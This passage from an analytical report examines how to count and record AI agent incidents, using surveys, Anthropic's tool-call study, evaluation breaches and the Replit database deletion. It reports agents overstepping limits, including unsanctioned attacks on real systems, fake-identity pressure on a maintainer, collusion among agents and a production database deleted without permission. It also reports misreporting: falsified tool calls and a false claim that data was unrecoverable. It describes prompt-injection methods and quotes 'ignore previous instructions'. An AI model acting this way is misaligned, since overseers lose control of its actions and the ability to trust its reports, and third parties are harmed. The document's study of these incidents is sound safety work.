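Check Point's categories extend well beyond agents, to include employees' use of unauthorized AI tools and phishing messages that criminals wrote with AI. NeuralTrust asked a narrower question, but its results contain only yes and no answers, so anyone who was unsure either had to guess or is missing from the results.

Much of the uncertainty comes from agents that the security team doesn't know about. In the Token Security survey, 68% of respondents had high confidence in their visibility into their organisation's agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown ones in the past year. At least half of all respondents were therefore confident despite having found unknown agents. Such discoveries are partly a sign of a good search, because an organisation that never looks won't find any.

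ServiceNow's figures are lower, with 24% of respondents in the UK and 37% in India having found unregistered agents in production. Only 53% of UK security teams had a full and accurate record of the agents they ran. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* similarly reports that 47% of organisations can't reliably list all their agents. According to Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, fewer than half of more than 300 security executives could confidently say where their agents were or what they could access.

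Only 21% of respondents to the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents, so an agent may keep its credentials after its project ends and its owner leaves. In the Zenity survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. If nobody is responsible for an agent, its mistakes may go unnoticed or unreported.

An organisation with a complete list of its agents would still misclassify some incidents if it could not tell agents' activity from people's. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish the two, which is a particular problem when agents and people share credentials. SecureWorld reports that 54.5% of organisations require and enforce a unique identity for each agent, while another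 32.2% require one but don't enforce the rule consistently.

If an organisation leaves some agents off its list, it undercounts its agents and may also miss their incidents, so the calculated incident rate per agent could be too high or too low. If it records a listed agent's mistakes as human errors, the rate will be too low.

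## Developers' records and test runs with a known denominator

A firm that doesn't know how many agents it runs can't calculate an incident rate per agent. The model's developer is better placed, because it receives every request an agent makes to the model. Organisations that test agents also know their denominator, because they decide how many runs to start. For both, incidents are harder to count than requests or runs. A developer may see a tool call without learning what it did, and a tester may overlook a run that went wrong.

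### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies exposure. Its researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, through which other firms' software uses its Claude models. Claude then read each call in context and judged what the call did, how risky it was and how people supervised it. About 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering.

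The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls. Errors in these calls would be the hardest to repair, so they are a better unit of exposure for lasting harm than tool calls in general. A count of all tool calls would be the same for an agent that reads 1,000 files as for one that sends 1,000 emails, even though only the emails can't be taken back. The 8,000 calls are not necessarily errors, since the user may have wanted the email sent.

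The study can't show how many runs contain an irreversible action, because Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. Suppose a million calls, 8,000 of them irreversible, came from 10,000 runs of 100 calls each. The irreversible calls could be spread over as many as 8,000 runs (80%) or concentrated in as few as 80 (0.8%).

Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. An agent that makes 500 calls to finish a task is 50 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that makes 10. The 73% is a share of calls, so the share of agents with a human in the loop could be quite different.

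When Anthropic checked Claude's judgements by hand, Claude was nearly always right that a call had no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. However, customers may review an agent's work in ways that Anthropic can't see. Anthropic also can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude orders takes place. The riskiest group of calls inserted hidden code for stealing API keys, and Anthropic believes that many such calls were security tests.

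Anthropic can link the requests in Claude Code, its coding agent, so it can publish rates for whole sessions and turns. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, with a median of about 45 seconds. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

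In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help. The interruption rate measures supervision, and only a small, unknown share of interruptions are near misses, where the action would have done damage.

The study is most useful for the exposure factor in the identity. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so incidents would have doubled in about six weeks even if the number per user had stayed constant. A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Neither study counts harm, so Anthropic has published a denominator for its agents without a matching count of harms.

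### Ten runs out of 122

Evaluators can count their test runs and observe what happened in them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, running it 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so these events are hazards under the OECD's definitions, although AISI calls the episode an incident.

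Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. With so few runs, chance alone could have moved the result a good deal, and the Wilson interval is a standard way to express this. For an observed share *p* in *n* runs, its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here the limits are 4.5% and 14.4%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 3.3% to 13.1%, but it works badly for rare events. If all 122 runs had gone well, it would give an interval of exactly zero, as if 122 clean runs had proved failure impossible. The Wilson interval would extend to 3.1%. AISI would need about 38,000 clean runs to bring that upper limit below one in 10,000.

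The average also hides large differences between models. The table works out the shares from AISI's counts.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

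AISI used Mythos 5 in more than a third of the runs. If it had divided the runs equally among the seven models and each model's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 3.4% instead of 8.2%. The overall rate therefore depends on how AISI divided the runs as well as on how the agents behaved.

All of these intervals assume that the runs were independent, but some were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. AISI also notes that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity, so they aren't 19 separate pieces of evidence. The true uncertainty is wider than the table shows, but we can't calculate how much wider from the published counts.

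The test conditions further limit what can be concluded from the figure. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution, though similar behaviour occurred in runs with the correct instructions.

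The 8.2% is therefore the share of runs in which agents went out of bounds on this challenge with those filters off. It doesn't estimate how often a customer's agent would do so with the filters on, and the interval doesn't account for that difference because it covers only chance variation under the same conditions. The rate could also be higher in ordinary use, since a customer may give an agent credentials that AISI's agents lacked, and a filter for cyberattacks may not react when an agent deletes the wrong database.

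### One breach with several denominators

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face also began in a test, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of these joined the attack. OpenAI's report did not include the number of participants, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

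The number of victims depends on the definition. Hugging Face was the main victim, and the agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. A count of companies named as attacked would include only Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into a user's account at another service.

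METR did not publish the exact number of agents launched. The table shows what the rates would be if "tens of thousands" meant 20,000 or 90,000.

| What is counted | Number | Per 10,000 agents, if 20,000 launched | Per 10,000 agents, if 90,000 launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the message board | 1,200 | 600 | 133 |
| Agents that joined the attack | 700 | 350 | 78 |
| Hugging Face servers on which agents ran code | 41 | 21 | 4.6 |
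| Outside parties whose systems or accounts agents entered | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Main victims | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, a newspaper could truthfully report either that 3.5% of them took part in a cyberattack or that there was one main victim for every 20,000 agents. Both figures would describe the same week, but the second is 700 times smaller.

Of the 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 took part in the attack, a participation rate of 58%. But that total includes agents whose runs had ended before the attack began on 11 July, three days after the board appeared. They could not have joined, so including them understates how willing the others were to take part. Epidemiologists avoid this error by counting only the people still at risk when an outbreak starts. METR found that the vast majority of agents active on the board on the afternoon of 11 July took part.

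Misconduct also depended on the task. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. An evaluator who removed most of the unsolved tasks might measure a much lower rate of misconduct in the same agents.

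About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model may have been more prone to join, but these percentages alone don't establish that. If OpenAI had launched 19 research-model agents for every Sol agent, equal participation rates would have produced the same split.

The 700 agents recruited one another, so they are not independent cases. They provide a sample of only one evaluation for judging whether this kind of evaluation leads to a breach.

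### Events that nobody counted at the time

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions more than 17,000 recorded events in the attacker's action log, but the company did not yet know which model had driven the agents. OpenAI had the records of the runs and connected them to the breach on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity in its own systems. Until then, Hugging Face could count only the agents' actions, and OpenAI could count only the runs.

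According to OpenAI, an agent left the first unauthorized message on 12 May, and an internal team observed such messages later that month. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but Axios reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. So people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem weeks before anyone recognised its extent. If the company had counted serious incidents in its evaluations at the end of June, it could easily have missed this one.

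Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The AI Incident Database lists Anthropic's disclosure as three incidents, one for each model that broke into a company's systems.

If a developer calculates a rate before it discovers such breaches, the rate will have the right denominator but too small a numerator. "No incidents in 10,000 runs" is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer reports who or what looked for incidents, in which records, and how many known cases the same search would have found.

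AISI's discovery depended partly on luck. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, and the alert came on 28 July because an agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It searched all the runs only after the alert, using automated scans and expert readers. It is now auditing past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed.

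Two independent searches of the same runs can help estimate how many bad runs both missed. In a hypothetical audit, a scan finds eight bad runs and human readers find 10, with five runs on both lists. The scan found five of the readers' 10, which suggests that it catches half of all bad runs. If so, its eight are half of a total of about 16. The two searches together found 13, so about three remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if both searches tend to catch the same obvious cases, as scans and people probably do.

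The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard it can be to search such records thoroughly. METR had about 1,300 transcripts covering slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Its investigators could read only a small part of them, so they left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

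On 4 August, two testing organisations, one of them AISI, reported further cases from July in which models had tried to compromise outside systems and sometimes succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Developers and evaluators had begun searching their records more closely, so the cluster of disclosures that summer doesn't show that agents had started to behave worse.

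### What a prompt-injection test estimates

The agents in these tests went out of bounds without an attacker. To find out how agents respond to one, researchers plant an instruction in a web page or email, have an agent read it and count how often the agent obeys. The attack success rate has a clear denominator, the number of attempts, but it covers only one link in the chain that leads to harm:

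field incidents = tasks × chance of meeting an attack × chance that the attack succeeds × chance that success causes harm

Usage data can supply the number of tasks. Estimating the chance that an agent encounters an attack requires measurements of the places agents read, and the public web is the easiest of these to search.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They got 27,860 matches, but more than half were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses searched.

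This figure doesn't measure an agent's chance of meeting an attack, because agents don't visit pages at random and an attacker would choose pages that agents are likely to read. The search could also find only injections with familiar wording, and it didn't cover private emails, the route that EchoLeak used. A single site can also shift the figure. One template, which asks the model to tell a story, appeared on 1,463 pages on only two hosts (roughly, websites).

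Many of the injections are also not attacks on users. Site operators placed 81% of them, often to deter or identify bots, and the most common template is a request for random numbers. An agent that obeys such an instruction may produce a useless summary, but its user is unlikely to lose money.

Khodayari and colleagues then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish the main content from hidden notes, the share fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. By contrast, the refined email attacks in Das and colleagues' tests succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both studies measured attack success rates, but they used different attacks, models and tasks.

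The success rate and the chance of meeting an attack must refer to the same kind of attack. Multiplying eight pages per million by 85% would treat every prank and anti-bot notice as a carefully refined attack. The example below uses figures for ordinary web injections where they exist and invented figures elsewhere.

| Link in the chain | Value | Basis | Cases remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 million | Invented | 10,000,000 |
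| Chance of meeting an injection | 0.016% | 20 random pages per task, at eight per million | 1,600 |
| Chance that the agent obeys | 1% | Near the top of the range for structured pages | 16 |
| Chance that obeying causes harm | 10% | Invented | 1.6 |

The result of 1.6 incidents assumes that agents meet injected pages as often as random browsing would suggest, so it is not a forecast. If they met such pages 100 times as often, the total would be 160. A better test score may not reduce the number of incidents. If a developer halved the attack success rate while attacks became three times as common, incidents would rise by 50%.

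Google's security researchers looked for such a trend in several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, the archive that Khodayari and colleagues also used, and reported their results in April 2026. They searched for known phrases, had Google's Gemini model judge the intent of each match and reviewed the results by hand. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave neither the number of malicious pages nor their share of the web, so the increase doesn't show the chance of encountering an attack. The snapshots also exclude most social media.

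Most of the malicious pages Google found looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Some were meant to steal data or delete files, but Google found no significant number of the advanced attacks that security researchers published in 2025. At least on the public web, agents were not yet likely to encounter the attacks that do best in laboratory tests.

The chance that success causes harm depends on what the agent is allowed to do and who can stop it. In AISI's most serious case, the agent did everything it could to get its code accepted, and a person prevented the damage by refusing. Lasting harm usually requires an irreversible action, and Anthropic's 0.8% is the share of calls that are irreversible in ordinary use. An attacker who takes control of an agent will try to choose an irreversible call, so an estimate of harm should instead be based on how many agents can make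 one without approval.

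## What a record of an agent incident must contain

An investigator needs a record of the run to work out why an agent did lasting damage, and an analyst needs one to decide which count the event belongs in. Two papers propose detailed schemes for such a record. Both schemes suit investigators better than statisticians, and neither paper reports testing its scheme on real logs.

### Seventeen fields and the questions they answer

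The scheme by Pustozerova and colleagues has 17 fields in three groups, which cover the agent's trajectory, its capabilities and how several agents work together (orchestration). Two of the authors wrote it from contributions by 23 experts, who advised on their own specialities and did not necessarily endorse the rest. The table below merges some of the fields.

| Group | Field | Question it answers |
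|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | Messages and reasoning | What did the user ask for, and how did the agent arrive at its actions? |
| | Data and memory reads and writes | Did somebody tamper with what the agent had stored? |
| | Data provenance | Which document or website did the false information come from? |
| | Permitted and exercised autonomy | Could the agent act without approval, and did it? |
| Capabilities | Trust boundaries | Which inputs and systems did the designers trust? |
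| | Available and used tools | What could the agent have done, and what did it do? |
| | Actions on the operating system | What changed on the computer itself? |
| | Identity and authentication tokens | Whose permissions did the agent use for each call? |
| | Delegation chain | Who started the task, and through whom did it pass? |
| Orchestration | Planned and actual set of agents | Which agents took part, and did the designers expect them to? |
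| | Messages between agents, and protocols | Did a faulty or malicious instruction pass from one agent to another? |

The scheme records both what the design allowed and what happened for autonomy, tools and the set of agents. If the plumber's payment went out without approval, either a control that required approval failed, or the controls worked as designed and the firm had given the agent too much freedom. The bank's log looks the same in both cases. Autonomy can also vary within a run, since an agent may need approval for payments but not for edits to the supplier list.

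A version number is enough to record a fixed document, but if the agent can write to its memory, Pustozerova and colleagues call for a full copy, because manipulated content may have disappeared by the time anyone looks. For tools, they call for the exact arguments and responses. Without these, an investigator can't tell whether a payment tool was broken or the agent gave it the wrong account number.

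When an agent operates a web browser, its logs may show only a click at a certain point on the screen, but an investigator needs to know that the agent pressed "Approve". Pustozerova and colleagues describe this as an open research problem, along with how to document autonomy and how much activity to keep from before and after an incident.

### From fields to causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from the possible causes of an incident and ask what evidence would confirm them. They borrow the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from an unsafe act to the organisation behind it. Their framework has three kinds of cause:

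- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data, its system prompt and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to users and tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the task and its surroundings, such as a vague request, excessive access to tools or a planted instruction.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes visible behaviour and doesn't imply that agents think as people do.

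One incident can have all three. In the invoice example, a forger planted an instruction in text that no person could see, the scaffolding passed that text to the agent, and the agent mistook the instruction for a legitimate one. The developer could filter hidden text, and the firm could block invoices from unknown senders.

The evidence also comes in three kinds: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. A user's prompt mainly helps identify contextual factors, and a log of recent software changes helps identify system factors. The model's written reasoning can help identify all three kinds of cause, although Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always match how the model reached its output.

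Applying the framework to EchoLeak using public information showed that the attacker's email was clearly a contextual factor and that Copilot's filters had failed. But Copilot might have mistaken the hidden commands for a genuine request, or identified them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Determining which happened would require the activity logs and the model's reasoning, which the public advisories did not include.

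Pustozerova and colleagues focus on security and add three kinds of information to this framework. They record memory reads and writes to detect tampering, record delegation and trust boundaries to find where a breach began, and record communication between agents to detect threats that arise from their interaction.

The older framework by Ezell and colleagues also includes items that the 17 fields lack: the exact model version, the settings needed to rerun the agent, and the state of each tool before and after the incident. The model version is also necessary for calculating a rate for each model. A usable record would combine the two lists.

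### The Replit deletion, field by field

Public sources leave many such fields empty across hundreds of cases in the Agent Incident Registry. The Replit deletion shows which fields stay empty even when the victim publishes a running account. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts and posted about it on X as he went.

Some facts are well supported. Replit used one database for both testing and live data, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data. Lemkin reported on the website of SaaStr, his community for software entrepreneurs, that the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent then wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered.

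The command is less certain. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, screenshots show the agent stating that it ran `npm run db:push` without permission after the database "appeared empty". That command runs a script defined in the project's own files, so its name alone doesn't establish what the script did. The agent's explanation also leaves open whether something else had already removed the data or a query had returned a false result. A log of the queries and their results could settle this, but the public has only the agent's explanation, and the agent was wrong about the backups.

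Sources also differ on which model Lemkin was using. Heise reports that he had apparently switched from Claude Opus 4 to the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4, while The Stack, a technology news site, describes a combination of the two. The Stack adds that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

This gap affects even the most quoted detail, Lemkin's 11 warnings in capital letters. SaaStr describes them as orders not to change the code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes Lemkin on the warnings just after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people, so they may have been about fake data. The message history would show what the warnings were about.

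The next table fills in all 17 fields from these accounts.

| Field | What the accounts contain | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Screenshots of selected messages | Partial |
| Reasoning | Only explanations the agent gave afterwards | Empty |
| Data provenance | No source for the "empty" result | Empty |
| Data reads and writes | Numbers of deleted records, but no log | Partial |
| Permitted autonomy | Lemkin's instructions forbade changes, but the software did not enforce this | Partial |
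| Exercised autonomy | The agent's statement that it acted without permission | Partial |
| Trust boundaries | No separation between test and live data | Filled |
| Available tools | Access to the live database, but no full list or versions | Partial |
| Tools used | One command, without its output | Partial |
| Actions on the operating system | Nothing beyond that command | Empty |
| Identity | Nothing on which database account the agent used | Empty |
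| Delegation chain | Lemkin gave the task, but any later handover is unknown | Partial |
| Authentication tokens | Nothing | Empty |
| Planned set of agents | Nothing | Empty |
| Agents that took part | Names of models, but not which did what | Empty |
| Orchestration protocols | Nothing | Empty |
| Messages between agents | Nothing | Empty |

One field is filled, seven are partial and nine are empty. If Replit ran only one agent, most of the orchestration fields would not apply, so a good form should distinguish "not applicable" from "unknown". It should also record the source of each entry, because two of the partial entries, on the command and on permission, are based largely on the agent's own statements.

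The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* contains even less about the agent. It has a date, a list of the parties, a short description and a machine-generated label that gives the cause as a "lack of capability or robustness". That label could fit almost any case of an agent deleting something by mistake. The entry doesn't mention the shared database, which SaaStr calls the biggest issue.

For its main repair, Replit still needed to know only that test and live data shared a database. The company began separating them within days, and its documentation now describes a separate production database for each published app. A nearly empty record can therefore be enough to prevent the same damage again. The missing fields would help explain why the agent ran the command, and so whether it might do something equally destructive where no such separation exists.

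### What statisticians need

Both schemes are designed to reconstruct single events, and neither has a field for exposure or severity. Log timestamps show when the agent acted, but not when anyone noticed the harm. Pustozerova and colleagues intend their fields to extend existing reporting schemes, so those schemes could supply the missing items. Without them, even a perfect reconstruction of an incident can't be used to calculate a rate.

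Exposure, unusually, cannot be measured from incident records alone. SaaStr mentions more than 100 hours of work before the deletion, but the public heard about those hours only because they ended badly, so they don't establish a rate of one deletion per 100 hours. To calculate a rate, Replit would have to count use by all its customers, including those who had no trouble. It already measures use for billing, and The Register quotes Lemkin on $607.70 in additional charges over three and a half days.

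The exposure count must also use the same categories as the incident records. In an invented example, a regulator receives 12 incident reports about agents that act without approval, which completed 40,000 runs, and three about agents that need approval, which completed 2,000. The agents that need approval have fewer incidents but a higher rate, at 1.5 per 1,000 runs compared with 0.3, perhaps because firms require approval for riskier work. The regulator could not calculate either rate if it counted runs without recording whether they needed approval.

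A record must state at least when the cause entered the system, when the harm happened and when somebody detected it. For a poisoned memory, these events may be months apart. In the Replit case, only the approximate time of detection is known. The AI Incident Database gives the date as 18 July, when Lemkin posted about the deletion, and The Register quotes him wondering whether the deletion had happened since his last session.

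With enough detection times, an analyst can correct recent counts for incidents that haven't surfaced yet. Let *n* be the incidents from a given month that people have detected so far, and *F* the share that past incidents suggest should have surfaced by now. The estimated final count is

*N* = *n* / *F*

If people have detected 12 incidents from March by the end of April, and they normally detect 60% by then, the final count should be about 20. This estimate assumes that detection delays haven't changed, and it can't account for incidents that nobody ever detects.

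Severity needs several fields because a single label is too ambiguous. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the Replit agent rated the damage 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asked it for a score. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry, describes permanent data loss, but Lemkin reported on 19 July that the rollback had worked.

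Sources disagree even about the project's value. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes a description of it as "a commercial grade app", whereas heise reports that it was a demo containing real data and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. SaaStr gives a similar figure for the total time he had spent on the project, so the 100 hours may not measure what he lost.

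A more useful record would list the data deleted, the data restored, the length of any outage, the money lost, the number of people affected and who assessed these effects. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage that affected customers. Without such details, a table could list both this case and the Replit case as "agent deleted a production database", though the harm to PocketOS seems to have been much greater. The OECD entry is also AI-generated, and the monitor's mistake about Replit is a good reason to check the entry's severity claims.

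### Objections to keeping so much

Complete logs take up space, and Pustozerova and colleagues regard storing them efficiently as an open problem. Much depends on how the software stores them. The model reads the whole message list at every step, so saving its full input each time stores the early messages again and again. If each of *k* steps adds *s* tokens, the fragments of text that models process, the total is

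*s* × *k*(*k* + 1) / 2

If an agent takes 500 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, saving the full message list at every step takes about 125 million tokens, or roughly 500 megabytes of English text. Saving each message once takes 500,000 tokens, or about 2 megabytes. An investigator can reconstruct every input from the smaller log if the software also records when it shortens or rewrites the list. Images, such as browser screenshots, would add considerably to both figures.

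Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation begins. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its policies. Ezell and colleagues also suggest longer storage for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions. If nobody suspects a poisoned memory until the default period has ended, the logs will already be gone, unless the agent was in a high-risk group with longer storage.

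Dropping unnecessary fields would save more, but there is little evidence about which fields those are. Pustozerova and colleagues do not settle which should be mandatory. A trial could give several investigators the same cases with different fields removed and compare their conclusions.

Personal data is a harder objection to keeping full logs, because an agent's log may contain a user's medical questions, or emails from people who never agreed to have them logged. The EU's data protection law requires organisations to collect no more than they need, but investigators can't know in advance what they will need. Ezell and colleagues propose anonymous identifiers for users and sessions, and redacted logs in incident reports. These measures reduce the risk, but someone still has to store the full text.

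Some customers have agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, but argue that strict rules about who qualifies for these agreements could reduce misuse. Such rules would solve only part of the problem, because a trustworthy customer's agent can still delete a database by accident.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as their system prompts and scaffolding. Ezell and colleagues suggest that investigators could examine these on the company's premises or through restricted access. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that fear of exposing intellectual property can lead to under-reporting, and cite the difficulty of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

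Even a complete log is worth little if the agent or an attacker can alter it. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want tamper-resistant storage, which makes changes difficult, or tamper-evident storage, which makes them visible. A common way to make changes visible is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short code, and changing the text almost always changes the code. The software calculates each code from the new log entry and the previous code:

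code(*n*) = H(code(*n* − 1), entry(*n*))

If someone edits entry 20, its code no longer matches. Hiding the edit would require recalculating every later code, so the firm should keep copies of recent codes where neither the agent nor an intruder can reach them. Erasing personal data would normally break the chain. The firm can avoid this by chaining a code for each entry instead of the entry's text, then deleting the text and keeping the code.

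A hash chain can't reveal entries that were false when the software wrote them, or actions that were never logged. It would have preserved the falsified tool calls that METR found in the Hugging Face transcripts, for example. Comparing the agent's log with independent records, such as the bank's, would catch some false or missing entries. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme could design an attack that leaves no trace in the required fields. How to guarantee complete and reliable reports remains an open question.

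### What to log and what to publish

Many of these objections apply more strongly to publishing information than to storing it. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore separate the evidence an organisation logs from the information it discloses, and suggest different levels of detail for public release, reproducing an incident and a court case. They don't specify which fields belong at each level. The following table shows one possible way to divide the fields for the plumber's invoice.

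| Evidence | In the firm's log | For an investigator | In a public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice | The file and its sender | The file, with unrelated personal details removed | "Instruction in an outside document" |
| Change to memory | Old and new bank details, with the time | The same, with account numbers masked | "Memory changed by outside content" |
| Payment | Amount, account, agent identity and approval | The same, with coded names | "Loss under $10,000, no human approval" |

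The public column uses fixed categories instead of a written account. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend this because a narrative can identify a victim, and they want each category to be broad enough to contain enough reports. A form with 10 industries, six types of tool, four levels of autonomy and five levels of severity would have 1,200 combinations. A collection the size of the Agent Incident Registry, with 487 records, would average 0.4 records per combination, so anyone who knew a company's industry and tools might recognise its incident. With four industries, three types of tool, two levels of autonomy and two of severity, there would be 48 combinations and an average of about 10 records in each.

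Broad categories also remove detail that other firms could use. A public record of the Replit case might read "coding agent, data deleted, no approval, data recovered". This would protect Lemkin's identity but omit the shared database, so another company with the same weakness would learn nothing from the record. Adding a category for the failed safeguard would solve this problem but create more combinations of categories.

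Publishing only totals doesn't fully protect victims either. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attack in which someone files false reports to learn about a competitor's incident. For example, a regulator might publish a category only when it has at least five reports. If the attacker files four false ones and the category then appears with a total of five, the attacker knows that one report is genuine. An attacker could also break into a company to trigger a legally required report, hoping that it will reveal confidential information.

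One possible defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise to published totals so that a single report makes little difference to what anyone can infer. With a standard form of noise and a fairly strong privacy setting (*ε* = 0.5), the error has a standard deviation of √2/*ε*, or about 2.8 reports. This hardly matters for a category with 300 reports, but it can make a category with three look empty or twice as large. The noise also does not remove false reports. Differential privacy is still only a proposal for agent incidents, and it would work worst for new kinds of failure, which begin with only a few cases.

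## Who could collect the data, and under what duties

The firm that runs an agent sees the damage it causes and the model's developer sees the requests, but neither has much reason to publish what it finds. A public authority could require both to report. As of December 2026, the EU and California have laws that require reporting from some companies for some kinds of harm, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. These laws cover few of the agent events in the public registries.

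### The EU's duty for high-risk systems

The EU's main reporting duty is in *Article 73*, as the European Commission publishes it. The provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that puts it on the market, must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. According to SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

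- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so within 15 days of the provider or, in some cases, the deployer (the organisation using the system) becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if a full one follows.

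The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect later investigation of the causes. For an agent, this could include wiping a poisoned memory. According to the appliedAI Institute, deployers must report serious incidents to the provider first and then to the authority. If they can't reach the provider, they take over its duty.

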